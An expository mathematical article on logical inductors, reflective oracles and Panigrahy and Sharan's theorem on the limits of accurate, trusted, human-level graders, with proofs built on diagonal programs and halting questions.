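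The definition of exploitation uses plausible worlds to value a trader's shares before the deductive process has settled which sentences are true. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D<sub>n</sub> true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". In each plausible world, the trader's cash and shares have a net worth. A trader exploits the market if these net worths, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

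The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets it.

Consider again a program M that outputs 1, outputs 0 or never answers, and suppose a market prices these three claims at 60, 60 and 10 cents every day. A trader can sell one share in each claim every day and take in $1.30. Once the deductive process has established that exactly one of the claims is true, each day's shares cost the trader $1 in every plausible world, leaving a profit of 30 cents. In the early days, all three claims may be true in some plausible worlds, but only for finitely many days, so the possible loss is limited. The trader therefore exploits the market even if the theory never settles what M does.

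A similar argument shows that a logical inductor's prices converge. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, because a trader could exploit any lasting incoherence, as in the example of M.

Other ways of revising probabilities need not converge. An obvious one is to start with a probability for each claim and condition on each theorem as somebody proves it. Learning that A implies B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, so it tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can therefore manipulate a computable reasoner. They can drive a statement's probability down by revealing many of its consequences, or up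 by revealing many statements that imply it. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's variant of Demski's process, which resists this manipulation and converges to coherent scores.

### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor for any deductive process. On each day, their program goes through four steps:

1. **List the traders.** No program can decide in general which programs run in polynomial time. The construction therefore pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it reaches the polynomial's time limit. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it trades nothing that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere in the list.
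2. **Cap their budgets.** For each trader and each whole number b, the construction makes a copy that scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so with a large enough b the copy trades exactly as the original does.
3. **Pool the orders.** The construction adds up the orders of all the copies, giving the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. The kth trader starts on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. The pool can never lose more than $2. If any copy gains without limit, so does the pool, because the copy's weight is fixed.
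4. **Set the prices.** The construction finds prices at which the pool's order for day n can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in any world. Over all days, the pool can then gain at most $1, so it does not exploit the market. By the third step, no trader does.

The last step must find prices that suit the pool's order, which itself depends on the prices. A rule can adjust any list of prices by raising the price of each sentence that the pool would buy and lowering the price of each sentence that it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the pool's order changes continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot make money in any world. These exact prices may be irrational, but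 fractions close enough to them keep the possible gain below 2<sup>−n</sup>. The program finds suitable fractions by trying one list after another.

### Diagonal programs

A logical inductor is a program, so one can write diagonal programs against it. For each n, the program R<sub>n</sub> computes the market's price on day n for the claim "R<sub>n</sub> halts", then halts if the price is below 50 cents and loops otherwise. If a price of 50 cents or more counts as the verdict "halts" and a lower price counts as "loops", the verdict is wrong for every n.

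Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the nth sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p, then that price tends to p as n grows. The market's score for the program R<sub>n</sub> on day n therefore approaches 1/2. Traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so some price near 50 cents balances the market. If orders could jump, a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, and no price would balance the market. After day n, one can compute that day's price and see what R<sub>n</sub> does, so the score of "R<sub>n</sub> halts" then moves towards 0 or 1.

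### A pattern in a slow program

Suppose a program p answers 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the claim "p answers 0, 1 or 2 on input n". Each φ<sub>n</sub> is a theorem, since the record of the run on input n proves it. Suppose these records grow so quickly with n that the deductive process proves φ<sub>1</sub> on day 1, φ<sub>2</sub> on day 10, φ<sub>3</sub> on day 100, and so on, reaching φ<sub>20</sub> on day 10<sup>19</sup>.

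Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n nevertheless tends to $1, a result they call provability induction. If the price dropped below 90 cents on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy one share in φ<sub>n</sub> on such a day, wait for the deductive process to prove φ<sub>n</sub>, and then repeat. Each purchase would earn more than 10 cents, with less than 90 cents at risk at any time, so the trader would exploit the market.

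It may be harder to predict which of the three answers p gives. The theorems still constrain the prices of "p answers 0 on input n", "p answers 1 on input n" and "p answers 2 on input n":

- The sum of the three prices on day n tends to $1.
- If the three answers are equally common and look random, each price tends to 1/3. "Look random" means roughly that no polynomial-time rule for selecting inputs, even one that uses the market's prices, picks out a set of inputs on which the answers have different frequencies. The same theorem gives a score near 0.1 to "this digit of π is a 7" if distant digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem.
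- Suppose a second program prints an error message only on inputs where p answers 0. Then the price of "p answers 0 on input n" is eventually at least as high as the price of "the second program prints an error on input n", apart from an error that tends to 0. This holds however long both programs take to run.

### Three theorems on halting

The results on halting also concern sequences. Take a quickly computable sequence of programs, each with an input.

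- **Learning of halting patterns.** If every program in the sequence halts, the score on day n of "the nth program halts" tends to 1.
- **Learning of provable non-halting patterns.** If the theory proves that each program in the sequence never halts, the score on day n of "the nth program halts" tends to 0.
- **Learning not to anticipate halting.** If no program in the sequence halts, and f is any computable function, the score on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0.

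The first theorem follows from provability induction, since the record of a halting run is a proof that the program halts. A grader that gives every claim a score of 1 also satisfies it, so the theorem is unimpressive by itself. Satisfying the first two theorems together is harder, because the scores must separate halting programs from provably non-halting ones by day n, even if the runs and the proofs are far too long to finish by then.

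The third theorem also covers programs that the theory cannot prove to run forever. It works because running such a program for f(n) steps proves that it does not halt within f(n) steps, so this weaker claim is a theorem even when "this program never halts" is not. The function f can grow very fast, for example as 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup>.

No similar theorem can hold for the plain claim "the nth program halts", because logical inductors are non-dogmatic, which means that a claim's score has a limit above 0 if the theory does not refute the claim. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, a third for at most 12.5, and so on, collecting infinitely many shares for at most $1. Some plausible world always makes the claim true, and in those worlds the trader's wealth grows without bound.

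For example, if ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor for ZFC gives the claim "Yedidia and Aaronson's 7,910-state machine halts" a score that converges to a limit above 0. But for every computable function f, the score it gives on day n to "this machine halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 as n grows.

A list of all programs meets none of the three theorems' conditions, because it mixes programs that halt with programs that don't. The theorems apply only if someone has a quick way to generate programs of just one kind.

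### Confidence in universal claims

Non-dogmatism also affects the example of the slow program p. The score of "p answers 0, 1 or 2 on input n" on day n tends to 1, but the score of the general claim "p answers 0, 1 or 2 on every input" tends to a limit below 1, because the theory cannot prove that claim. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know that a program never produces a forbidden output. One might therefore require the score of every true claim of this kind to tend to 1, which is a special case of Gaifman's condition. A theorem by Will Sawin and Demski shows a drawback of this requirement.

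A Π<sub>1</sub> claim means that every number passes a test that a program can carry out. "M never halts" is Π<sub>1</sub> because it means that M is still running after any number of steps. A Π<sub>2</sub> claim means that for every x there is some y such that x and y together pass such a test. "This program answers on every input" is Π<sub>2</sub> because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has answered.

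Sawin and Demski obtained their result at a July 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that also produced *Inductive Coherence* and *Logical Induction*. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), if computable scores converge to 1 on all true Π<sub>1</sub> sentences and have some plausible coherence properties, then some short true Π<sub>2</sub> sentences have arbitrarily low limiting scores.

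A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let χ be the sentence "For every k, the score of this sentence is below 1/k on some day after day k." This is a Π<sub>2</sub> sentence, because a program can compute the score on any given day. Suppose χ is false. Then for some k, the score of χ is at least 1/k on every day after day k. This is a true Π<sub>1</sub> claim, so its score tends to 1. But the claim contradicts χ, so coherence in the limit makes the score of χ tend to 0, which is impossible if that score stays at or above 1/k. So χ is true. For every k, its score is therefore below 1/k on some day after day k, and since the score converges, its limit is 0.

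A theory that proves only truths does not refute χ, so a limit of 0 violates non-dogmatism. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no computable grader can be non-dogmatic, coherent in a weak sense in the limit, and certain in the limit of every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence. Logical inductors lack the third property. The theorem also counts against a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, which does achieve certainty about true Π<sub>1</sub> sentences, but with scores that no program can approximate.

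### When the scores become good

The theorems on logical inductors describe what happens as n grows but give no bound on how soon it happens, and no program can compute a general bound. Suppose a program could take any claim φ and any ε and compute a day after which the score of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Two searches run side by side would then decide whether φ is a theorem. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second tries smaller and smaller values of ε and looks for a day after the computed one on which the score is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. Otherwise the limit of the score is below 1, by non-dogmatism, and the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which claims are theorems of a consistent theory that can reason about programs.

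The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on only finitely many days. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, or for the first trillion days, and the theorems would still hold.

The traders in the proofs can be very slow to correct a bad price. In the example of the program p, a trader that buys a share in φ<sub>2</sub> on day 2 gets paid on day 10. If it then buys a share in φ<sub>11</sub> on day 11, it gets paid on day 10<sup>10</sup>. If it buys its next share the day after that, it gets paid on a day whose number has ten billion and one digits. Garrabrant and colleagues chose these traders to keep the proofs simple and note that cleverer ones could profit faster, but the criterion only requires that profits be unlimited eventually.

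Another limit on the claim that a logical inductor can outpace proof is that it measures time in days. Each trader has only polynomial time on day n, but setting the prices can take much longer. The construction tries lists of fractions and checks each list against every relevant assignment of truth values. For a hundred unrelated sentences, there are 2<sup>100</sup> such assignments. Computing the score of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n may therefore take longer than running p on input n. For slow enough programs, however, the scores are ready long before the run could finish, because the time needed to compute the scores for day n is a computable function of n.

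The guarantee is weaker for a single claim about a single program. If the theory proves the claim, its score tends to 1, but Demski's approximation already provides that. The claim also belongs to many sequences. For example, "p answers 17 on input 32" belongs both to the sequence of claims that p answers 17 on input n and to the sequence of claims that p answers n on input 32. Patterns in these sequences may improve the claim's score before anyone can run p. But no theorem guarantees this improvement by the day the user needs an answer, and the construction cannot concentrate its effort on the user's claim.

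Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare them to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. No program can compute Solomonoff's predictions, but practical methods that combine the forecasts of many simple models rest on a similar idea. For logical induction, they suggest choosing a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then finding approximate prices by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks. They leave open whether the resulting scores would be good.

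## A grader consulted by the programs it grades: reflective oracles

The diagonal program does not contradict a halting oracle, but only because the oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, which cannot consult it. No oracle with fixed answers could always be right about programs that consult it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) showed in *Reflective Oracles* that an oracle can answer questions about such programs without contradiction if it may give some answers at random.

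### The query and the two conditions

The programs in this section may toss coins and consult the oracle. A program M therefore has some probability of outputting 1, some of outputting 0, and perhaps some of running forever. A query consists of M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it means roughly "Does M output 1 with probability above p?" The oracle answers yes or no. Each query has its own fixed probability of getting a yes, and repeated queries get independent answers.

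Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- if M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle always answers yes;
- if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle always answers no.

M's probabilities here are those it has when consulting this same oracle. The conditions are therefore circular, and it takes a proof to show that an oracle satisfying them exists.

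Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes if p is below 0.5 and no if p is above 0.7. In between, it may give either answer or choose at random. If M always outputs 0 or 1, this gap shrinks to a single point, M's exact probability of outputting 1. Each query can then halve the interval known to contain that probability, so twenty queries locate it to within a millionth without running M.

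### The program that does the opposite

Let O(D, 1/2) be the oracle's answer to the query "Does D output 1 with probability above 1/2?", and consider this program:

```
program D:
    answer = O(D, 1/2)
    if answer is "yes":  output 0
    if answer is "no":   output 1
```

If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. Only one value of q is consistent with the two conditions:

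| Probability q of "yes" | Probability that D outputs 1 | What the conditions require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always yes | no |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | always yes | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always no | no |
| 1 | 0 | always no | no |

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin toss. Repeating the query doesn't change this. If a program makes its query 1,001 times and does the opposite of the majority answer, the same reasoning leaves q = 1/2 as the only possibility.

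The answer to this query carries no information about D, but the answers to other queries do. The oracle always answers yes for p = 0.49 and no for p = 0.51, so D must output 1 about half the time. No one can predict the output of a particular run, because it depends on a coin the oracle has not yet tossed. A logical inductor also gives a score of about 1/2 for the diagonal program R<sub>n</sub>, but R<sub>n</sub> tosses no coins, so a longer computation reveals what it does.

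A program that does what the oracle predicts, outputting 1 on "yes" and 0 on "no", is consistent with q = 0, 1/2 or 1. So there are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree even about a program that always halts.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues looks for two infinite tables that fit together. One gives the probability of "yes" for every query. The other gives every program M a number e(M), which is meant to be its probability of outputting 1. The proof treats what remains of a half-finished run as a program too, so the rules can describe one step at a time:

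- If M stops, e(M) is its output, 0 or 1.
- If M takes an ordinary step, e(M) equals the number for the rest of the run.
- If M tosses a coin or consults the oracle, e(M) is the average of the numbers for the possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities.
- The oracle answers yes to the query (M, p) if e(M) is above p and no if e(M) is below p. If they are equal, any probability of "yes" is allowed.

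Applying these rules to any pair of tables gives a set of permitted new pairs. The proof needs a fixed point, a pair that is among its own permitted successors. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, provides one. Brouwer's theorem, which gives the prices of a logical inductor, doesn't apply because the last rule jumps from "no" to "yes". Kakutani's theorem allows a jump if every intermediate value is permitted at the point where it happens, and random answers provide those values. For D, the rules send every q below 1/2 to 1 and every q above 1/2 to 0, while 1/2 may be sent to any value from 0 to 1, including itself. An oracle limited to definite answers would have no fixed point for D.

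At a fixed point, e(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0. The last rule then guarantees both conditions.

If M may run forever, e(M) can be misleading. Suppose a program E avoids the coin toss by using thresholds near 1/2 instead of 1/2 itself. For n = 3, 4, 5, ..., it asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 + 1/n, and whether it is above 1/2 − 1/n. E outputs 0 if the oracle ever answers "yes" for a threshold above 1/2, and 1 if the oracle ever answers "no" for a threshold below 1/2. If e(E) were above 1/2, E would eventually output 0, which requires e(E) = 0. If e(E) were below 1/2, E would eventually output 1, which requires e(E) = 1. So e(E) is exactly 1/2, and E runs forever. The oracle answers queries about E as it would for a program that outputs 1 half the time, although E never outputs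 anything.

### A search that settles on an oracle

Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike and colleagues found a method that works in the limit. They list all queries and search through partial oracles. At level k, a partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 2<sup>−k</sup>. The search tests it by running the programs in those queries for k steps, with every possible combination of coin tosses and answers. Runs that take longer, or that make a query beyond the first k, count as unfinished. If the finished runs already violate one of the two conditions, the search discards the partial oracle. Otherwise, the search tries to extend the partial oracle to level k + 1, changing the probabilities only slightly, and backtracks if no extension passes the test.

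Rounding the probabilities of a reflective oracle gives a partial oracle that passes at every level, so the search never runs out of candidates. Each level has only finitely many candidates, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The search therefore settles on a single sequence of partial oracles, which converges to a reflective oracle. This oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can approach it by revising its answers, though the program's output doesn't show when they are close to final.

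No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities to any desired precision. If one could, a program D′ could estimate the probability of "yes" for the query (D′, 1/2) to within 1/3, without making the query, and output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D′ tosses no coins and always halts, so its output is fixed and the probability of "yes" must be 0 or 1. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish these, so D′ would output the opposite of the oracle's answer, contradicting the requirement that the answer be correct. D avoids this contradiction because it receives only a random answer, not the probability of that answer.

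### Why the answers do not decide halting

The obvious way to test whether a program A halts is unreliable with a reflective oracle. The test uses a program H that runs A and then outputs 1, and submits the query (H, 1/2). If A halts, the oracle answers yes. If A runs forever, H outputs nothing, so neither condition applies and the oracle may still answer yes every time.

The post *Multibit reflective oracles* points out that an oracle cannot also report endless loops in programs that have access to it, because of the diagonal argument from the halting theorem.

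Leike and colleagues prove that no other method of deciding halting works with every reflective oracle. If one did, it would work with a limit computable oracle. If its verdicts were right with probability above 1/2, a query about the method itself would make them certain. A program could then compute the oracle's probabilities by going through the successive approximations until it found one that no later approximation differs from by more than 1/4. It would check each approximation by using the method to decide whether a search for a larger difference ever halts. But a program that can compute the oracle's probabilities can contradict them, as D′ does. They conclude that randomising removes the information needed to decide halting.

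This argument applies to every limit-computable reflective oracle, but other reflective oracles can contain more information. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that any probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable from some reflective oracle. The oracle can store the distribution in its answers about a program that never outputs anything, because the conditions don't constrain those answers. Some reflective oracles therefore contain a solution to the halting problem, as some consistent guessers do.

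### Agents that predict one another

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world. Their example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that know each other's text, and each simulates the other, neither finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help if both players consult it.

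With a reflective oracle, each player needs only one query. The first asks whether the second plays heads with probability above 1/2, and plays heads if so. The second makes the same query about the first, and plays tails if so. If the second player favoured heads, the first would always play heads, and the second would then always play tails, a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if the second player favours tails. Both players must therefore choose heads with probability exactly 1/2.

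This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The oracle supplies the randomness. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn during a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives some probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. This requires a class of strategies that also contains the best responses for a player who is uncertain which strategies in the class the others use. For decades, people knew only small examples, because a player who considers every strategy in a class usually needs to be more powerful than any of them. The strategies that programs can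 compute with a fixed reflective oracle form a large class that meets the requirement and includes every computable strategy.

Leike and colleagues used this class for players who don't know the game they are in. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They also extend the oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs, where the completed probabilities of all the outputs must add up to 1. Another application is Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Earlier work on it had assumed, without giving an example, that its strategy belonged to the class of strategies it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses reflective oracles for agents that predict themselves and each other.

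All the players must consult the same oracle, because an oracle's answers are about programs that consult that oracle, and the same program may behave differently with another reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people. They find it more sensible for a single agent predicting itself and suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture.

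### A predictor among its own hypotheses

jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, describes a similar problem for Solomonoff's predictor. Because the predictor is not computable, an environment that contains it may fall outside its hypotheses. An ordinary oracle only moves the problem. It enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger class is again too hard to compute with that oracle.

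With a reflective oracle, a predictor can belong to its own class of hypotheses and be optimal for that class. Optimal means that the predictor gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any given hypothesis gives it, where the fraction depends on the hypothesis but not on the sequence. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that this predictor can learn rules that cover only part of a sequence.

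Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn the rule for the even-numbered bits if someone uses its forecasts to choose the odd-numbered ones, though a normalised version succeeds. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even-numbered bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on the others. This hypothesis is in the predictor's class because the predictor itself is.

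The length of the rule's description therefore limits how much the hypothesis can outperform the predictor. If the fraction for this hypothesis is 2<sup>−100</sup>, the predictor can give the correct even-numbered bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, because each time at least doubles the hypothesis's advantage, which can never exceed 2<sup>100</sup>. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. Kusum proves similar results for rules that give only probabilities, or only a range of probabilities.

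The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. For example, if it keeps giving bits forecasts between 60% and 70%, the weighted proportion of 1s among those bits eventually comes arbitrarily close to that range. Bits with forecasts near the ends of the range get less weight.

Kusum also constructs an optimal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. It stores the hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110 and so on. A sequence can begin with only one of these strings, so this changes at most one forecast along it and reduces its probability by at most a factor of three. It is an open question whether the original predictor already has this property.

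### Versions that a program can compute

None of these predictors is a program, because they all need the oracle. But some smaller versions of the oracle are computable. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n queries about programs that consult the oracle only on those same n queries, and at most B times each. They turn the queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers, so any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria will find the answers. For D's query alone, the game has three players.

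The post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable oracle for questions about programs that run briefly enough and can query the same oracle. A program that computes the oracle's probabilities in order to contradict them, as D′ does, must exceed the time limit, so the limit can make the oracle computable. Some answers are still uninformative, because D needs only a few steps and the only consistent answer to its query is a coin toss.

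## A grader that may abstain and is trusted: the theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan

When a program does the opposite of whatever a reflective oracle answers about it, the oracle answers at random. An ordinary grader A can abstain instead, but it then misses a true claim. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) points out that people who assume A is sound can give a short proof of the claim A misses.

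### When to give up

A sound grader has no obvious rule for deciding when to abstain. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) consider a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest total time. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the patient should receive only the faster one, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any division of the time between them is equally good.

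Suppose each rate comes as a program that computes it to any desired precision. A solver can compare the two rates ever more precisely until it finds which is larger, but if they are equal, the comparison never ends. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a solver that answers every such question gets infinitely many wrong. They also show how to write down a question, only slightly longer than the solver's text, that it gets wrong.

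There is a sound solver that takes a time limit as a second input and returns "I don't know" when the time runs out. It gives a correct answer with a proof if the rates differ and the limit is long enough, but abstains at every limit if the rates are equal. The limit is necessary because a solver that could recognise the questions it can never answer without one could tell whether two such programs compute the same number, which no program can do in general.

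A grader with a time limit may return "don't know" simply because it ran out of time. But for some programs, no limit is long enough. Suppose a program runs the grader on the program's own text with a limit of one minute, then two, then three and so on, and stops if the grader ever returns "runs forever". A sound grader can't return that verdict at any limit, because the program would then stop and the verdict would be false. The program therefore does run forever.

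### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that take an instance of a task and either solve it or abstain. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it abstains. This is soundness. For a randomised system, every answer that has a positive probability must be correct.
- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
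- A system is a human-level reasoner if it has a positive probability of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

People can trust a system because of a proof, tests or both, and that trust can be mistaken. A system can also be accurate without anyone being able to show that it is.

The theorem is that no system has all three properties. An earlier version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), called accuracy "safety" and human-level reasoning "artificial general intelligence". The newer terms are less likely to mislead, since a system that never makes a false claim can still be dangerous.

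### The proof

In the simplest case, A tosses no coins and always finishes:

```
program G:
    if A(G) is "halts":  loop forever
    otherwise:           stop
```

If A returned "halts", G would loop and A would be wrong. So if A is sound, it returns something else, and G halts. People who trust A can conclude from this argument that G halts, but A cannot return that verdict.

In this case, trusting A only saves time. Since A always finishes, even somebody with no opinion on whether A is sound can run it on G, see that it returns "don't know", and conclude that G stops.

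The full proof allows A to toss coins and to run forever on some programs, and it concerns a stronger claim, that a program halts on every input. It uses traces, which are complete records of finished runs of A. The new version of G takes a program P and a trace T as input:

1. If T is not a correct record of a run of A on P, G stops.
2. If T does not end with the verdict that P halts on every input, G stops.
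3. Otherwise, G runs P on the input (P, T) and returns the word "Not" followed by P's output.

Checking a finite trace always terminates. Only the third step can run forever, and only if A has wrongly certified P. So if A is sound, G halts on every input.

Suppose there were a trace T in which A certifies G. On the input (G, T), G would have to return "Not" followed by its own output on that input. No finite output satisfies this, so G would call itself forever, and A would be wrong. A sound A therefore has no such trace, so its probability of certifying G is 0. Panigrahy and Sharan state this step for any A, but it requires soundness, because a grader that wrongly certifies everything also certifies G.

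Trust matters more here than in the simple case. The claim covers infinitely many inputs, so nobody can establish it by running G.

### Planning and time limits

The task in a planning problem is to find a sequence of moves from a starting state to a goal, or to show that none exists. Any program can be turned into a planning problem, with its configurations as the states, its steps as the moves, and halting as the goal. Panigrahy and Sharan take a program that halts only if A returns "does not halt" for it. If A is sound, the program never halts, so the planning problem has no solution. People who trust A have a short proof of this, but A has to abstain. If A always finishes, there is also a solvable planning problem that A cannot confirm is solvable.

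A further version sets a time limit T:

```
program S:
    if A("S halts within T steps") is "false":  stop
    otherwise:                                  loop forever
```

S halts only if A returns "false", and that verdict is correct if A is sound, so S does not halt within T steps. The length of this proof does not depend on T, apart from the digits needed to write T down. But if A returned "false" in fewer than T − c steps, where the constant c covers the few steps S takes outside A, S would halt within the limit and the verdict would be wrong. If T is a trillion, A needs almost a trillion steps to reach a conclusion that people who trust A can prove in a few lines.

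This result is about speed, since whether a program halts within T steps is decidable. A can run S for T steps and then return "false". S halts soon afterwards, but after more than T steps, so the verdict is still correct. A different grader that assumes A is sound can return "false" almost at once, because S does not call that grader.

Panigrahy and Sharan also state this result for graphs. The configurations of S become the points of a graph of size T, and a short program describes the graph by listing the neighbours of any given point. A needs nearly T steps to report that no path leads from the start to a halting configuration.

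### Harmful states and other properties

The same construction works for claims about harm. Suppose some states of a computer count as harmful:

```
program H:
    if A("H never enters a harmful state") is "true":  enter one
    otherwise:                                         stop
```

If A is sound, it does not return "true", so H is harmless, but A cannot certify it. For any other non-trivial semantic property, the program runs A on itself to check for that property. If A returns "yes", the program behaves like some program that lacks the property, and otherwise like one that has it.

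Panigrahy and Sharan call any property of a program's behaviour semantic, including its behaviour before it produces an output. This definition is broader than the one in Rice's theorem, so the proof needs extra conditions. A must always finish, and running A must not by itself determine whether the program has the property. For example, if A entered harmful states while it ran, H would be harmful whatever it did next. The theorem also does not cover "halts within five steps", because a program that begins by running A usually takes longer than that.

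Rice's theorem rules out a sound grader that always gives a verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem allows the grader A to abstain and gives a particular program H on which it must. Somebody who runs only certified programs loses little in practice, because a sound grader never certifies a harmful program and H is harmless. They could even recover H by running A on it and seeing that A abstains.

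### Calibrated graders

Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a weaker condition, calibration. If a calibrated randomised grader returns "halts" about a program with a probability p above 0, the program's own probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same must hold for the verdict "does not halt". A grader that always abstains on a program meets the condition for that program.

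Usually, calibration means that forecasts of 70% come true about 70% of the time over many cases. Here the grader's probabilities have to match the program's own probabilities for every program. A program without coin tosses halts with probability 0 or 1, so a calibrated grader cannot return "halts" for it half the time, however uncertain the answer is. A logical inductor gives a diagonal program a score of about 1/2, and a grader that returned "halts" with that probability would fail this test.

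The theorem is that for every calibrated grader that always finishes, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the grader abstains with probability 1. The program runs the grader on the program's own text many times and compares how often the grader returns "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads, using a statistical procedure that picks the more frequent of the two with probability at least 0.99. If "halts" seems more frequent, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it halts.

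| Probability p of the verdict "halts" | Program's probability of halting | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | more than 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1 | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| between 0 and 0.5 | at least 0.99 | less than 0.75 |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | nothing |

In the second row, the procedure usually runs forever because there is no difference to find. Only the last row is consistent with calibration, so the grader never returns "halts" for a program that almost certainly halts.

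The proof does not quite show that the grader abstains with probability 1, because it leaves out the case where the grader returns "does not halt". The program fails to halt with probability at most 0.01, so the definition allows the grader to return that verdict with probability up to about 0.25. This gap does not affect the main conclusion. Anyone who assumes that the grader is calibrated can still prove that the program halts with probability at least 0.99, and the grader never returns "halts".

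### The missing premise

The person who proves that G halts on every input uses the premise that A is sound, a premise that A itself may not have. Another grader, B, that has this premise can certify G by the same short proof. The theorem therefore separates A from any person or other machine that can reason from the assumption that A is sound.

Giving A the premise that it is sound does not work. Suppose A searches for proofs in a theory that proves A is sound. That theory also proves that G halts on every input, so A finds the proof and certifies G, which no sound grader can do. This is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

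The size of the human's advantage depends on where the premise that A is sound comes from. If A is a simple tool that recognises a few kinds of loop, ordinary mathematics may be enough to prove it sound, and the person is just using a stronger theory than the tool. If A searches for proofs in ZFC, ZFC cannot prove that A is sound unless ZFC is inconsistent, so the person has to believe something that ZFC does not prove. If trust in A rests on tests, the conclusion that G halts is no more certain than the tests. An undetected bug could lead A to certify G, and G would then run forever on some input while everyone who trusted A thought they had a proof that it always halts.

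Under these definitions, a sound grader can stop being a human-level reasoner because somebody begins to trust it, even if the grader itself does not change.

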